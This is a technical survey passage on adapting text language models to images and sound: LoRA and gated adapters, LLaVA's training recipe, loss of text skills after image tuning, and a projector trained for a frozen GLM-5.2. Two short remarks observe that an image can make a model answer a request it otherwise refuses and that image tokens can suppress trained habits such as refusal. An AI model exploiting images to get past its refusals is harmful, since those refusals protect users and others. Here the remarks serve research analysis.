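For a request with an image, $s_V$ is 1 and $s_A$ is 0, even if the question is spoken. For sound without an image, $s_A$ is 1 and $s_V$ is 0. For plain text both are 0, and only $W$ remains.

According to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), the frozen language model has 3.8 billion parameters. For images, the LoRA has 370 million parameters, and the encoder and projector together have 440 million. For audio, the LoRA has 460 million, and the encoder and projector together also have 460 million. These LoRAs are large. The audio LoRA has rank 320, so for a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix it trains about a fifth as many weights as the matrix contains.

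Microsoft argues that cross-attention with a frozen language model scores lower on images than full tuning does, and that its own method nearly closes the gap. Phi-4-multimodal averaged 72.0 over 15 image and video benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL, whose developers tuned the language model, scored 68.7 with 3.8 billion parameters and 73.3 with 8.3 billion. These results support the claim that separate LoRAs can compete with full tuning. They are weaker evidence about cross-attention, because the comparison includes no released model known to use it, and nobody trained both designs on the same language model and data. According to the survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), it is still unclear whether separate, shared or mixed LoRA matrices work best.

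### Branches that run only on the new input

In *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters*, Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues (2026) wanted to add sound to an embedding model without changing any of its existing outputs. An embedding model turns each text, image or video into one vector for search. Companies store millions of these vectors, and any change to the model makes the stored vectors inconsistent with new ones.

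After each of the model's 28 layers they attached a small network, which they call an adapter:

$$A(h) = W_{\mathrm{up}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{down}}\,\mathrm{LN}(h)\big)$$

Here LN rescales the vector $h$, $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ shrinks it from 2,048 numbers to 384, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function similar to GELU, and $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ expands the result back to 2,048. If the input contains sound, the software replaces $h$ with $h + A(h)$. Otherwise, it returns $h$ without running $A$. Flamingo's gates are learned numbers that can take any value, whereas this gate is an on/off switch that isn't trained.

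The 28 networks have 44.2 million parameters and the resampler that supplies the audio tokens has 16.4 million, together about 3% of the two-billion-parameter model. In one run, the right caption for a recording was among the first ten search results 63.1% of the time with the resampler alone and 66.5% with the networks added. Over three runs, the gain ranged from 3.4 to 5.4 percentage points. The group also added thermal images, which raised the corresponding share for those images from 22.4% to about 78%. With both additions loaded, the outputs for text, ordinary images and video were identical to the original model's.

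These results come from one small model that produces vectors rather than text. The group did not train the same networks without the switch, so it did not measure whether the switch itself reduces accuracy.

Brown and colleagues apply the switch to individual tokens. Their vision-only branches work beside the language model's own parts. Leaving out a rescaling step, the feed-forward part of a layer computes

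$$h_i' = h_i + F(h_i) + m_i\,\Delta F(h_i)$$

where $F$ is the original network, $\Delta F$ is the new branch, and $m_i$ is 1 for an image token and 0 for a text token. One variant adds similar branches to the attention matrices. These models have no separate encoder. Patches enter through a simple linear layer, and the branches take over the encoder's work.

The group trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model from scratch for each design, using the same total computation each time. Every design except the one without extra weights added 0.4 billion parameters. The scores are averages over 16 sets of questions about images.

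| Where the extra weights are | Score |
|---|---|
| No extra weights | 39.0 |
| Separate encoder | 44.4 |
| Vision-only branches, layers 1–8 | 45.0 |
| Vision-only branches, all 28 layers | 39.4 |
| Vision-only branches, eight layers spread out | 37.6 |
| Vision-only branches, layers 21–28 | 35.1 |
| Branches for all tokens, layers 1–8 | 42.3 |

The branches matched an encoder only when they were in the first eight layers and processed only image tokens. Brown and colleagues suggest that image tokens benefit most from separate processing while they are still close to raw patches. This finding may not apply to Flamingo or Llama 3, because their new layers receive images that an encoder has already processed.

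The group also added the branches to a language model that had finished its text training. The branches again did about as well as an encoder trained from scratch, and text scores stayed within a point of those of a model trained only on text. But training also updated the language model's own weights, and 70% of the training data was text, so the experiment doesn't show how well the branches would work on a frozen model.

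### When text behaviour stays exactly the same

An adapted model gives exactly the same output probabilities as the released model under three conditions:

- The request contains no image or sound, including in earlier turns of the conversation.
- All the original weights are unchanged.
- The new parts do not run, or add exactly zero.

The software must also give the model the same text, including any instructions it adds that the user can't see. Bit-for-bit identical results also require the same numerical precision, low-level software and grouping of requests, because each can change how the computer rounds.

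| Design | Original weights | New parts on a text-only request | Text behaviour identical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projector with a frozen language model | Unchanged | Unused | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 vision layers | Unchanged | Skipped | Yes |
| Flamingo's blocks, if they run without an image | Unchanged | Feed-forward part runs | Only before training |
| Phi-4-multimodal | Unchanged | LoRA switched off | Yes |
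| Ordinary LoRA | Unchanged, or merged with the LoRA | Run | No |
| Modality-gated adapters | Unchanged | Skipped | Yes |
| Brown and colleagues' branches, added to a finished model | Changed | Skipped | No |

Tonmoy and colleagues criticise Flamingo's method because it preserves the original model only until training changes the gate values. The criticism is correct for Flamingo's formula, because without an image cross-attention has nothing to add, but the new feed-forward network would still change the text vectors. Llama 3.2 avoids the problem because its software skips the new layers entirely when there is no image. Tonmoy and colleagues also criticise LoRA for changing the output on every input. This applies to ordinary LoRA but not to Phi-4-multimodal, where text-only requests bypass it, provided the server switches it off correctly. If a server left the image LoRA on for a text-only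 request, the answer could change without an error message.

None of these designs preserves the released model's behaviour once an image is present, even a blank one. In Phi-4-multimodal and the modality-gated model, the new weights also act on the words of the question. In Brown and colleagues' design, the words still pass only through the shared weights, but self-attention mixes information from the image tokens into the words' vectors. The same is true of a projector with a frozen language model. A model can therefore refuse a written request exactly as it did at release, but answer the same request when a picture accompanies it.

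### Size and effort compared with a projector

The designs above add weights in many of the language model's layers. In the largest Flamingo model, each new feed-forward network has two matrices of 8,192 by 32,768, or about 537 million weights in total. The model has 12 of these networks, which account for more than six billion of its ten billion new parameters.

| System | Language model | New weights inside its layers | Share |
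|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Flamingo | 1.4 billion | 1.2 billion | 86% |
| Largest Flamingo | 70 billion | 10 billion | 14% |
| Llama 3, largest version | 405 billion | 100 billion | 25% |
| Phi-4-multimodal, images | 3.8 billion | 370 million | 10% |
| Modality-gated adapters, sound | 2 billion | 44 million | 2% |

LLaVA-1.5's projector, by comparison, is 0.3% of its language model's size. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a 50-million-parameter adapter for a frozen 743-billion-parameter model, which is less than 0.01% of the model's size.

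Training also takes widely varying amounts of computing time. DeepMind trained the largest Flamingo on 1,536 chips for 15 days. Meta used about 246,000 processor-hours for the smaller Llama 3.2 vision model and 1.8 million for the larger one. The largest BLIP-2 took at most about 3,500 processor-hours, on older processors. Much of the gap between Meta's models and BLIP-2 probably comes from the amount of data, since Meta used nearly 50 times as many images.

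Cross-attention also takes more engineering than a projector, whose output enters the model as ordinary input vectors and requires no changes to the layers. To add cross-attention, Meta had to alter the model's structure and divide it among processors in groups of four original layers and one new one. Small rounding errors also became a problem, probably because the image enters at many layers and the errors build up, so Meta had to switch part of the training to higher precision. For speech, Meta chose an adapter of about 100 million parameters that feeds its output directly into the input sequence.

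Cross-attention has an advantage with large images. In Meta's training data, an image had 2,308 tokens on average and its text only 192. With a projector, all 2,500 tokens would pass through every layer of the language model, but with cross-attention only the 192 text tokens do.

Whether a frozen language model needs new weights inside its layers probably depends on the model and the task. In Tonmoy and colleagues' experiments with sound, adding 14.8 million parameters inside the layers raised the share of correct captions in the first ten results by 2.5 points. In the group's earlier work, enlarging the resampler by 11.8 million parameters brought no gain, and with more data it lowered the share from 71.7% to 67.5%. The 743-billion-parameter model with the small adapter scored 71.4% on MMMU, while the largest Llama 3, with 100 billion new parameters, scored 64.5%. Much of that difference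 may be due to the newer language model, but the result shows that a very large frozen model can work well with images without new weights in its layers.

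## Training data, trainable weights, cost and lost text skills

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector, using captioned images. In the second, called visual instruction tuning, they trained the projector and the language model together on questions and answers about images, with the encoder still frozen. Many later systems follow the same plan. The second stage improves the answers but also changes the released language model's weights, which can weaken its text skills.

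### Stage one: captions

For the first stage, Liu and colleagues selected 595,000 captioned images from CC3M, a collection of about three million. They ignored noun phrases that appeared fewer than three times, then went through the rest from rarest to most common, adding up to 100 captions containing each phrase. This kept rare subjects in the data while limiting repetition of common ones.

Each image became a one-turn conversation. A request such as "Describe the image concisely", picked at random from a list of eleven, served as the question, and the caption served as the answer. Training minimised the loss

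$$L = -\sum_{l \,\in\, \text{answer}} \log p(y_l \mid \text{image}, y_1, \dots, y_{l-1})$$

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer, including the marker that ends it. The image tokens and the question are only input and add nothing to the loss. If the model gives the two tokens of a very short answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is 0.69 + 2.30, or about 3.0. If training raises the second probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 1.4. The second stage uses the same loss but lets training change more weights.

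The first stage made one pass over the data in about 4,650 steps of 128 images each. It took less than four hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

After this stage, a system can do more than write captions. Before LLaVA-1.5's second stage, Liu and colleagues asked it what colour shirt a man was wearing, and it answered in a full sentence that the shirt was yellow. When they also told it to use a single word or phrase, it answered "Yellow." The training data so far consisted only of captions, so the ability to follow this instruction must have come from the frozen language model.

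Using more captioned images improves results, but slowly. In the experiments on encoder size by Li and colleagues, which covered only this first stage, the average loss per token for the seven-billion-parameter Vicuna with the 304-million-parameter encoder fell from 2.056 with one million captioned images to 1.932 with ten million. This means the typical probability of the correct next token rose only from about 13% to 14.5%. The 13-billion-parameter Vicuna reached a loss of 1.977 with one million images, slightly better than the smaller model did with three million.

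Li and colleagues also got a lower loss when training on captions from CC12M than on those from the noisier LAION-400M, and concluded that caption quality matters. The comparison is weak evidence for this because they measured each loss on held-out captions from the training collection, and noisy captions are harder to predict however well the projector works.

### Instruction data from a model that saw no images

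In 2023, there were few collections of conversations showing the many ways people ask about pictures, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write one. They used GPT-4 as a text-only model, giving it human-written captions for each picture and a list of the objects in it with their coordinates. The pictures came from COCO.

One image shows people loading luggage into a black SUV in an underground car park. GPT-4 received five captions and, for each object, a name and four numbers marking the corners of a box around it. From these it wrote a short conversation about the vehicle and where it was parked, a long description of the scene, and a reasoning question about the challenges the people faced. The full set has 158,000 examples, made up of 58,000 conversations, 23,000 descriptions and 77,000 reasoning questions. People wrote only a few examples of each type for GPT-4 to imitate.

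This method is cheap, but GPT-4 could not check its answers against the picture. Its answer about the luggage also discusses the passengers' comfort and the driver's view. These points are plausible, but training on them may teach a model to write about things the picture does not show. The data also lacked variety. LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the lack of such questions in training.

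The second stage made three passes over these examples, using 32 per step, for a total of about 14,800 steps. The learning rate, which scales how much each step changes the weights, was a hundred times smaller than in the first stage. The second stage took less than ten hours on the same eight processors.

The resulting model could name Elon Musk in a photograph, although neither stage's training data included a picture of him. CLIP's training data probably did include such pictures, and the language model had already learned his name. At least in this case, the two stages seem to have trained the system to use what its parts had already learned.

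### The data mixture of LLaVA-1.5

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on 558,000 captioned images in the first stage and 665,000 examples in the second. Most of the new examples came from existing academic datasets of questions about images. When a question had a short answer, they added an instruction to answer with a single word or phrase, so that the model would not learn to answer everything briefly. The next table continues from the version with a two-layer projector, which scored 47.3% on GQA, 1,355.2 on MME and 27.8 on MM-Vet. Each row adds one change to the row above.

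| Change | GQA | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on outside knowledge and on text in images | 50.0 | 1,377.6 | 29.6 |
| Questions about parts of the image | 50.3 | 1,426.5 | 30.8 |
| Images of 336 instead of 224 pixels | 51.4 | 1,450.0 | 30.3 |
| GQA's own training questions | 62.0 | 1,469.2 | 30.7 |
| Text-only conversations | 62.0 | 1,510.7 | 31.1 |
| Language model of 13 instead of 7 billion parameters | 63.3 | 1,531.3 | 36.1 |

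Training on GQA's own questions raised the score on that benchmark by almost 11 points, while the other two scores barely moved. High scores on such tests therefore partly reflect practice on the test. The roughly 40,000 text-only conversations that Liu and colleagues added came from ShareGPT, where users share their chats with ChatGPT. The MME score rose by 41 points with this addition, although the conversations contained no images.

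LLaVA-1.5 needed far less training data than comparable models. Its seven-billion-parameter version scored 78.5% on VQAv2, while Qwen-VL scored 78.8% after training on 1.4 billion captioned images and 50 million other examples. Both models' training data included VQAv2's training questions. Liu and colleagues also found that they could randomly discard up to 75% of LLaVA-1.5's training data without much loss in performance.

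### Hardware and hours

Training LLaVA-1.5 on eight A100s took about six hours for the first stage and 20 hours for the second. This was roughly twice as long as LLaVA took, because LLaVA-1.5 uses larger images, which produce more tokens. In May 2023, the LLaVA project offered a lighter version that took three hours to train and cost $40.

The baseline in *V-GIFT* (2026) is a recent low-budget recipe that combines LLaVA-1.5's open data and method with a newer seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Full tuning on the 665,000 examples took about 12 hours on four H100 processors. If an H100 rents for three dollars an hour, this stage costs about 144 dollars. *V-GIFT*'s own method adds 10% more examples, built from tasks such as working out how far a picture has been rotated, and takes about 14 hours.

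Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, ran both stages on a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with only two H100s.

| Training run | Language model | Stage one | Stage two | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Vicuna | 4 hours, 8 A100s | 10 hours, 8 A100s | 112 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna, 13 billion | 6 hours, 8 A100s | 20 hours, 8 A100s | 208 |
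| *V-GIFT* baseline | Qwen, 7 billion | Not stated | 12 hours, 4 H100s | 48, stage two only |
| Choi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 7 hours, 2 H100s | 40 hours, 2 H100s | 94 |

The last run took a lot of processor time for such a small model, probably because its second stage used images of up to 672 by 672 pixels, four times as many pixels as in LLaVA-1.5. Even so, all these runs took less than a thousandth of the processor time that Meta used for the smaller Llama 3.2 vision model. The figures leave out failed attempts, the cost of writing the data, and the training of the encoder and the language model.

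### Frozen, LoRA or fully tuned

Full tuning needs much more memory than running a model. Training stores each trainable weight and its gradient, and Adam, the training algorithm Liu and colleagues used, adds two running averages per weight. This commonly takes about 16 bytes per trainable weight, or 112 gigabytes for seven billion weights, which is more than the 80 gigabytes on a large A100. LoRA might train only 20 million weights, which need about 0.3 gigabytes, plus 14 gigabytes for the frozen model. Both methods need further memory for intermediate results.

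With more compression, LoRA tuning fits on old hardware. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) stored Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 8.3 billion parameters, at four bits per weight and trained about 20 million LoRA weights on two T4 processors with 16 gigabytes each. Training the encoder as well would have exceeded the budget. Qwen2.5-VL could already handle images, so this example shows the hardware needed to adjust such a model, not to add vision to a text-only one.

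LoRA does not necessarily save time. In *SVIT* (2023), the second training stage of a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 took about 21 hours on eight A100s with either LoRA or full fine-tuning. With LoRA, every example still has to pass forward and backward through all the layers.

LoRA comes close to full tuning on image tasks. The LLaVA project reported that LoRA gave LLaVA-1.5 results comparable to full tuning while using less memory. *VL-Adapter* (2021) tested another kind of small trained module inside a language model, which averaged 77.4 over four tasks, against 78.1 for full tuning. In *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models* (2026), LoRA beat full tuning on captioning, avoiding invented objects, question answering and reasoning, over three repeated runs. But that work started from Qwen3-VL, which could already process images, and full tuning may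 damage such a model more than it helps.

Freezing the language model can lower scores on image tasks a lot. With BART, a small early language model, *VL-Adapter* reports 64.7% on VQA when the language model is tuned and 39.1% when only a projector is trained. Tuning the CLIP encoder as well changed either score by less than one point. *VILA* (2024) found that a system with a frozen language model could answer questions reasonably well without examples, but learned poorly from examples in the prompt until the language model was tuned.

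The effect of freezing also depends on the adapter. *What matters when building vision-language models?* (2024) compared a projector-type adapter with cross-attention, using the same language model, Mistral-7B, and the same encoder. Microsoft's report on Phi-4-multimodal lacked this comparison. According to *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024), cross-attention did much better when the language model and encoder were both frozen. When LoRA added 200 million trainable weights across the two, cross-attention did worse than the projector type, although it had 2.5 billion new parameters and the projector type only 740 million. The tests put four examples in each prompt, which *VILA*'s result suggests is hard for a frozen model with a projector. Cross-attention's lead in the frozen setting might therefore be smaller without examples.

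Reading text in images seems to need the most tuning. *Mono-InternVL* (2024) describes a model that has no separate encoder and processes images with new weights inside the language model. Its developers trained two versions on 20 million examples, one with the attention layers frozen and one with them trainable, then gave both the same instruction tuning on LLaVA's data.

| Test | Attention frozen | Attention trainable |
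|---|---|---|
| GQA, photographs | 59.1 | 59.9 |
| AI2D, science diagrams | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| DocVQA, documents | 39.5 | 49.3 |
| ChartQA, charts | 27.2 | 49.5 |

A standard encoder would already have done some of this work, so the gap may be smaller for an ordinary adapted model. A larger language model probably helps too. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* reports that the 50-million-parameter adapter on the frozen GLM-5.2 scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. Someone with a small released model and many documents to read has good reason to use LoRA, but there is less reason to tune a very large model.

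A frozen model keeps its text skills. *Omni-Embed-Mini* (2026) adds new inputs to a small frozen embedding model, and separately trained versions had the same scores, to four decimal places, on eight text tests.

### DeepSeek's own addition of vision

The Chinese company DeepSeek took a different route with DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, which it launched on its paid platform on 21 August 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek debuts multimodal language model competitive with Opus 4.8* (2026), the model builds on V4 Flash, a text-only model that DeepSeek released in April. V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token (NVIDIA, 2026). DeepSeek added vision modules and then continued training the model. DeepSeek has the original training data and far more computing power than most people who download its models.

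The model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-Exp*, compares the new model with the July version of V4 Flash on seven text tests. In all seven, the model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task in many steps.

| Text test | V4 Flash, July | With vision |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 82.7 | 83.9 |
| NL2Repo | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Cybergym | 76.7 | 75.3 |
| DeepSWE | 54.4 | 59.3 |
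| Toolathlon-Verified | 70.3 | 75.9 |
| DSBench-Hard | 59.6 | 63.6 |
| AutomationBench | 25.1 | 25.7 |

Six scores rose and one fell slightly. DeepSeek's announcement, which 0rand (2026) quoted on an Nvidia forum, describes the new model as equal to V4 Flash on text, including reasoning and world knowledge. The table supports this for agent tasks, but the continued training may have improved agent skills and hidden a loss caused by the images. The card includes no test of exact instruction following or of refusals.

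DeepSeek also ran the old model on two further tests that include images, ignoring the images, as a blind control. On ApexBench the score rose from 26.2 with the old model to 36.5 with the new one, but on Agents' Last Exam it rose only from 25.2 to 27.3, so the second test seems to depend little on seeing the images.

Developers outside DeepSeek have built an adapter for the same July model. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731-Vision* uses cross-attention to connect the model to Kimi K3's vision encoder and leaves the language model frozen. Text-only requests bypass the new parts. The adapted model scored 54.56% on MMMU, and its developers offer it as a starting point for more training. DeepSeek's model card has no MMMU score, so the two approaches cannot yet be compared directly.

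DeepSeek later built a separation between images and text into the model itself. Each layer of V4.1 Flash, from September 2026, has 384 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and routes each token to six of them, plus one that every token uses. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, the model adjusts this routing separately for image tokens so that they do not compete with text tokens for the same experts.

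### Losses on text tasks

Choi and colleagues measured text skills in six released systems whose developers had tuned the language model for images. They took the language model out of each system and compared it with a text-only reference model from the same family on text-only tests. Their main test was IFEval, a set of 541 requests with demands that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or an exact closing phrase. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The table shows each model's difference from its reference model in percentage points.

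| Adapted model | Reference model | IFEval | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-8B | −1.8 | −1.5 | +3.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-8B | −5.4 | −2.1 | +1.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-7B | −7.9 | −11.9 | −2.3 |
| InternVL3 | Qwen2.5-7B | −8.9 | −12.5 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-7B | −9.6 | −14.3 | −2.1 |
| Molmo2-O | Olmo-3-7B | −18.7 | −42.7 | 0.0 |

The failures were often simple. One model wrote too short an essay when asked for 1,200 words, and another wrote "My answer" when asked for the phrase "My answer is maybe". Qwen2.5-VL failed 91 requests that its reference model met, while the reverse happened on 39.

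Knowledge was affected much less. Neither MMLU nor BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short texts, fell by more than 2.3 points for any pair, and the average rose slightly on both. Choi and colleagues conclude that tuning harms tasks with strict rules for the answer's format. But IFEval and GSM8K also require the model to write a whole answer, while on MMLU and BoolQ it only has to give the right option a higher probability than the others. The losses could therefore reflect damage to all longer writing, although scores for writing short programs rose by 7.3 points on average across the five pairs tested, which is evidence against this. The losses on GSM8K could also reflect worse reasoning rather than badly formatted answers.

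The developers may not have started from the exact reference models. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, may have started from an earlier version of Qwen2.5 and then received chat training that differed from the reference model's. Part of each gap could therefore be unrelated to images.

Two controls address this problem. First, Choi and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B that its developers had trained further on text alone to handle long documents. It scored the same as the reference model on IFEval and 5.5 points higher on GSM8K, so further training does not always cause such losses. Second, they trained the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 themselves, once on images with questions and once on text instructions, using the same settings and number of steps.

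| Steps | IFEval, image training | IFEval, text training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| 1,000 | 36.8 | 53.1 |
| 5,000 | 39.7 | 54.3 |
| 10,000 | 43.6 | 55.8 |

The starting point is certain in this comparison, and image training lowered the score by 16 points while text training lowered it by four. This is the strongest evidence that the second stage itself causes the loss. Images may not be the cause, because the two datasets also differed in style. LLaVA's mixture contains many questions answered in a single word or phrase, and training on those could weaken a model's ability to follow long, exact instructions even without images. A third run on the same questions and answers with the images removed would help separate the two explanations.

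### The attention-sink explanation

Each layer computes self-attention several times in parallel, in units called heads. A head gives every earlier position a weight, and the weights must add up to one even when no position holds anything useful. Many language models have learned to put most of the weight on an early position, often the first, called the attention sink, which takes up the surplus weight.

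Choi and colleagues propose that training on images disturbs the attention sink. An attention head computes its weights from two trained matrices, and visual instruction tuning changes both. These changes have a larger effect at the sink position because the vector there contains a few extremely large numbers. The sink can then stop receiving the most attention, and the head spreads its attention over irrelevant positions. In their view, this makes the model worse at tracking exact wording, while facts stored in the feed-forward networks remain.

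They measure the strength of the sink before any image training. If $a$ is the share of a head's attention that goes to its sink, then

$$S = \mathrm{median}\left(\log\frac{a}{1-a}\right)$$

over the heads and positions in roughly the last ten layers. Qwen3-8B has $S = 2.36$, which means that a typical head puts 91% of its attention on the sink. For Qwen2.5-7B, $S$ is 1.18, or 76%, and for Olmo-3-7B it is 0.24, or 56%. Ranking the six pairs by $S$ gives almost the same order as ranking them by their losses on IFEval (a rank correlation of 0.97). Over 17 pairs the correlation is 0.88.

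A short proof shows why a strong sink might help. Suppose the sink starts with log-odds $G$, the quantity inside the median above, and tuning shifts the score of any other position relative to the sink by at most $B$. Then the share of attention outside the sink is at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,G - B}}$$

The limit is 43% with the median values for Qwen3-VL ($G = 2.36$, $B = 2.06$) and 98%, which is hardly a limit, with those for Qwen2.5-VL ($G = 1.18$, $B = 5.01$). In the tuned models, the first position received about 70% of the attention in Qwen3-VL and 3% in Qwen2.5-VL.

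Unlike Qwen2.5, Qwen3 also rescales the vectors that each head compares, so that very large numbers lose their effect. Olmo 3 rescales the vectors of all the heads in a layer together, which can leave some heads with a weak attention sink.

The correlation is useful for choosing a language model, since measuring $S$ takes about eight seconds on one processor. The sink is less convincing as an explanation for the loss of text skills. In the three-billion-parameter run, IFEval fell by 23 points in the first 1,000 steps while $S$ rose from 0.41 to 0.54. After that, $S$ fell to 0.20 while IFEval partly recovered. If a weakening sink had caused the loss, the sink should have weakened before IFEval fell. Choi and colleagues respond that $S$ predicts a run's final state, not its state at each step.

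The newer Qwen models also differ from the older ones in their data and training, and 13 of the 17 pairs use Qwen models. Ovis2-8B lost 17.9 points even though it has the same reference model as Qwen2.5-VL, and therefore the same $S$, so the training recipe also matters a great deal. Nobody has yet removed the rescaling from Qwen3 during image training to see whether its text skills collapse.

### Attempts at repair

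Choi and colleagues tried two repairs, and neither worked. They first added Qwen3's kind of rescaling to the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 before image training. By the first check, the model's IFEval score had fallen from 59.9 before the change to 11, and it stayed below the unmodified version's score throughout. Adding the rescaling late probably lowered the score because the other weights had been trained without it.

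They then tried to reverse the loss after training by merging the weights of Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL with those of their reference models. None of the seven settings recovered the loss in Qwen2.5-VL. The two mildest, a mix with 5% of the reference model and a plain average, did little further harm, while stronger methods lowered its scores by tens of points.

Mixing text-only examples into the second stage has better support. *VILA* reports that this recovered the lost performance on text tasks and also improved accuracy on image tasks. That is consistent with the gain LLaVA-1.5 showed after Liu and colleagues added ShareGPT conversations. The added text makes training longer, and the builder has to find examples that exercise the skills worth keeping, including refusing harmful requests, which ordinary chat data may rarely show.

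## A 50-million-parameter projector on a frozen 743-billion-parameter model

Freezing the language model avoids losses on text tasks. In 2026 Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, tried this on one of the largest released models, GLM-5.2, which came from the Chinese company Zhipu and accepted only text. Baseten aimed to add image input without affecting the model's text abilities, according to its July post *GLM 5.2 With Vision*. The team took the image encoder from Kimi K2.6, a model by another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, and trained only a projector. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, published in October, describes a revised method and repeats the experiment with six other language models. Baseten's page for the released system, *GLM-5.2-Vision (FP8)*, describes the encoder and GLM's weights as byte-identical to the originals.

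### Where the 49.5 million parameters are

Kimi's encoder, MoonViT, outputs 1,152 numbers for each patch of 14 by 14 pixels. The projector rescales these vectors and merges each two-by-two block of patches into one vector of 4 × 1,152 = 4,608 numbers. It has two layers, as LLaVA-1.5's projector does, which convert that vector into an image token of 6,144 numbers, the width of GLM's embeddings.

The first layer's matrix, $W_1$, has 4,608 × 4,608 = 21,233,664 weights, and the second layer's, $W_2$, has 6,144 × 4,608 = 28,311,552. Together they have 49,545,216 weights, and the layers' constants and the rescaling step add another 13,056 parameters. GLM has about 15,000 frozen parameters for every one that Baseten trained.

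Each image token covers a 28 × 28 pixel square, so a 448 × 392 picture becomes 16 × 14 = 224 image tokens. The released system accepts up to 4,096 tokens per picture.

### A starting point from Kimi's own projector

Kimi K2.6 has a projector of almost the same shape. *MoonViT K2.6*, immanuelpeter's repackaged copy of the encoder, lists the projector's layers as 4,608 to 4,608 and 4,608 to 7,168. Only the output width differs, because Kimi's embeddings have 7,168 numbers. The Baseten team therefore looked for a rule to convert Kimi's input space into the new language model's input space.

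They used words that both models know. Let $e_t$ be Kimi's embedding of word piece $t$ and $e'_t$ the new model's embedding of the same word piece. The team chose the matrix $A$ and vector $c$ that minimise

$$\sum_t \lVert A e_t + c - e'_t \rVert^2$$

over 95,369 shared word pieces. This is ordinary least squares, the method for fitting a straight line to points, and it takes minutes on one processor. The second layer of Kimi's projector is itself linear, so the conversion merges into it. If $x$ is the output of the first layer and $W_K$ and $b_K$ belong to Kimi's second layer, then

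$$A(W_K x + b_K) + c = (A W_K)\,x + (A b_K + c)$$

$A W_K$ has 6,144 rows and 4,608 columns for GLM, exactly the shape of $W_2$. The converted projector needs no extra parameters.

The conversion gives training a rough starting point at best, because the fit is poor. For conversions from Kimi to Qwen3, a family of released models from Alibaba, the remaining squared error was 77% to 89% of the total squared length of the target embeddings. There is also little reason to expect a rule fitted to words to be accurate for images. The finished projector's image tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.059 to the nearest word embedding in GLM's vocabulary, where 1 would mean the same direction. Random vectors of the same length reached 0.057.

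It may not have been essential either. The July version started from random weights and trained on 66,000 public images with questions and answers. Baseten reported that it scored about 55% on MMMU-Pro, close to the 56.8% in the October results.

### Training on conversations written by Kimi-K3

For the October version, the team collected images from 13 public sources and had Kimi-K3, a newer Moonshot model, write questions and answers about each, producing 131,072 conversations. Kimi-K3 was given the images themselves, unlike GPT-4 in the LLaVA project. Training on the Qwen3 models made two passes over the conversations, in 2,048 steps of 128 conversations each, and minimised the same loss on the answers as LLaVA's training.

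In the Qwen3 runs, the loss stopped improving for hundreds of steps and then dropped suddenly. With the 14-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.75 to 0.50 in 27 steps. Removing the image before the drop raised the loss from about 0.9 to 4.0, so the model was already using the image. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* suggests that the projector had not yet put the image's information into a form that the frozen model could interpret. When the image tokens were placed elsewhere in the sequence, or could attend to one another in both directions, the drop came anywhere between step 647 and step 1,230, but final MMMU scores still lay between 51.8% and 55.3%. A builder who stops training before the drop could wrongly conclude that the method has failed.

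The conversations also had an unwanted effect. GLM normally writes out its reasoning before answering, but the answers in the training data had an empty reasoning section, so the projector learned to produce image tokens that make GLM answer immediately. In the July run, Baseten found no reasoning in the first four batches of 512 answers after this stage. GLM's weights had not changed, so the image tokens alone had suppressed this trained habit. This matters for refusals too, since refusing is also a trained habit. The team compares such effects to prompt instructions, which a stronger prompt can override.

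### Maths problems shown as images

To restore the reasoning, the team used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training makes the better attempts more likely. They turned 16,384 competition-style maths problems into pictures. The text prompt only asked GLM to solve the problem in the image, so it could not succeed without reading the picture. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, first tried to solve each problem from the image without seeing the known answer, and the team kept only the problems it answered correctly.

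In the Qwen3 runs, the reward for each attempt was

$$R = v\,(0.25\,f + 0.25\,r + 0.5\,c)$$

where each letter is 1 or 0. The attempt gets $f = 1$ for a properly closed reasoning section, $r = 1$ if that section has any content, and $c = 1$ for a correct answer. $v$ is 0 if either the reasoning or the final answer is empty, which cancels the whole reward. A correct answer with reasoning earns 1, a wrong answer with reasoning earns 0.5, and a correct answer without reasoning earns nothing. The GLM-5.2 run combined its rewards differently.

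The model made eight attempts at each problem, and training compared them with one another. If two attempts earn 1 and six earn 0.5, the average is 0.625. Training then keeps GLM frozen and adjusts the projector to produce image tokens that make the two correct attempts more likely and the others less likely.

In the July run, one answer in the fifth batch contained some reasoning, and a single update based on it was enough to make reasoning more common. The reward then rose towards 0.8. On the Qwen3 models, this stage helped the small ones most:

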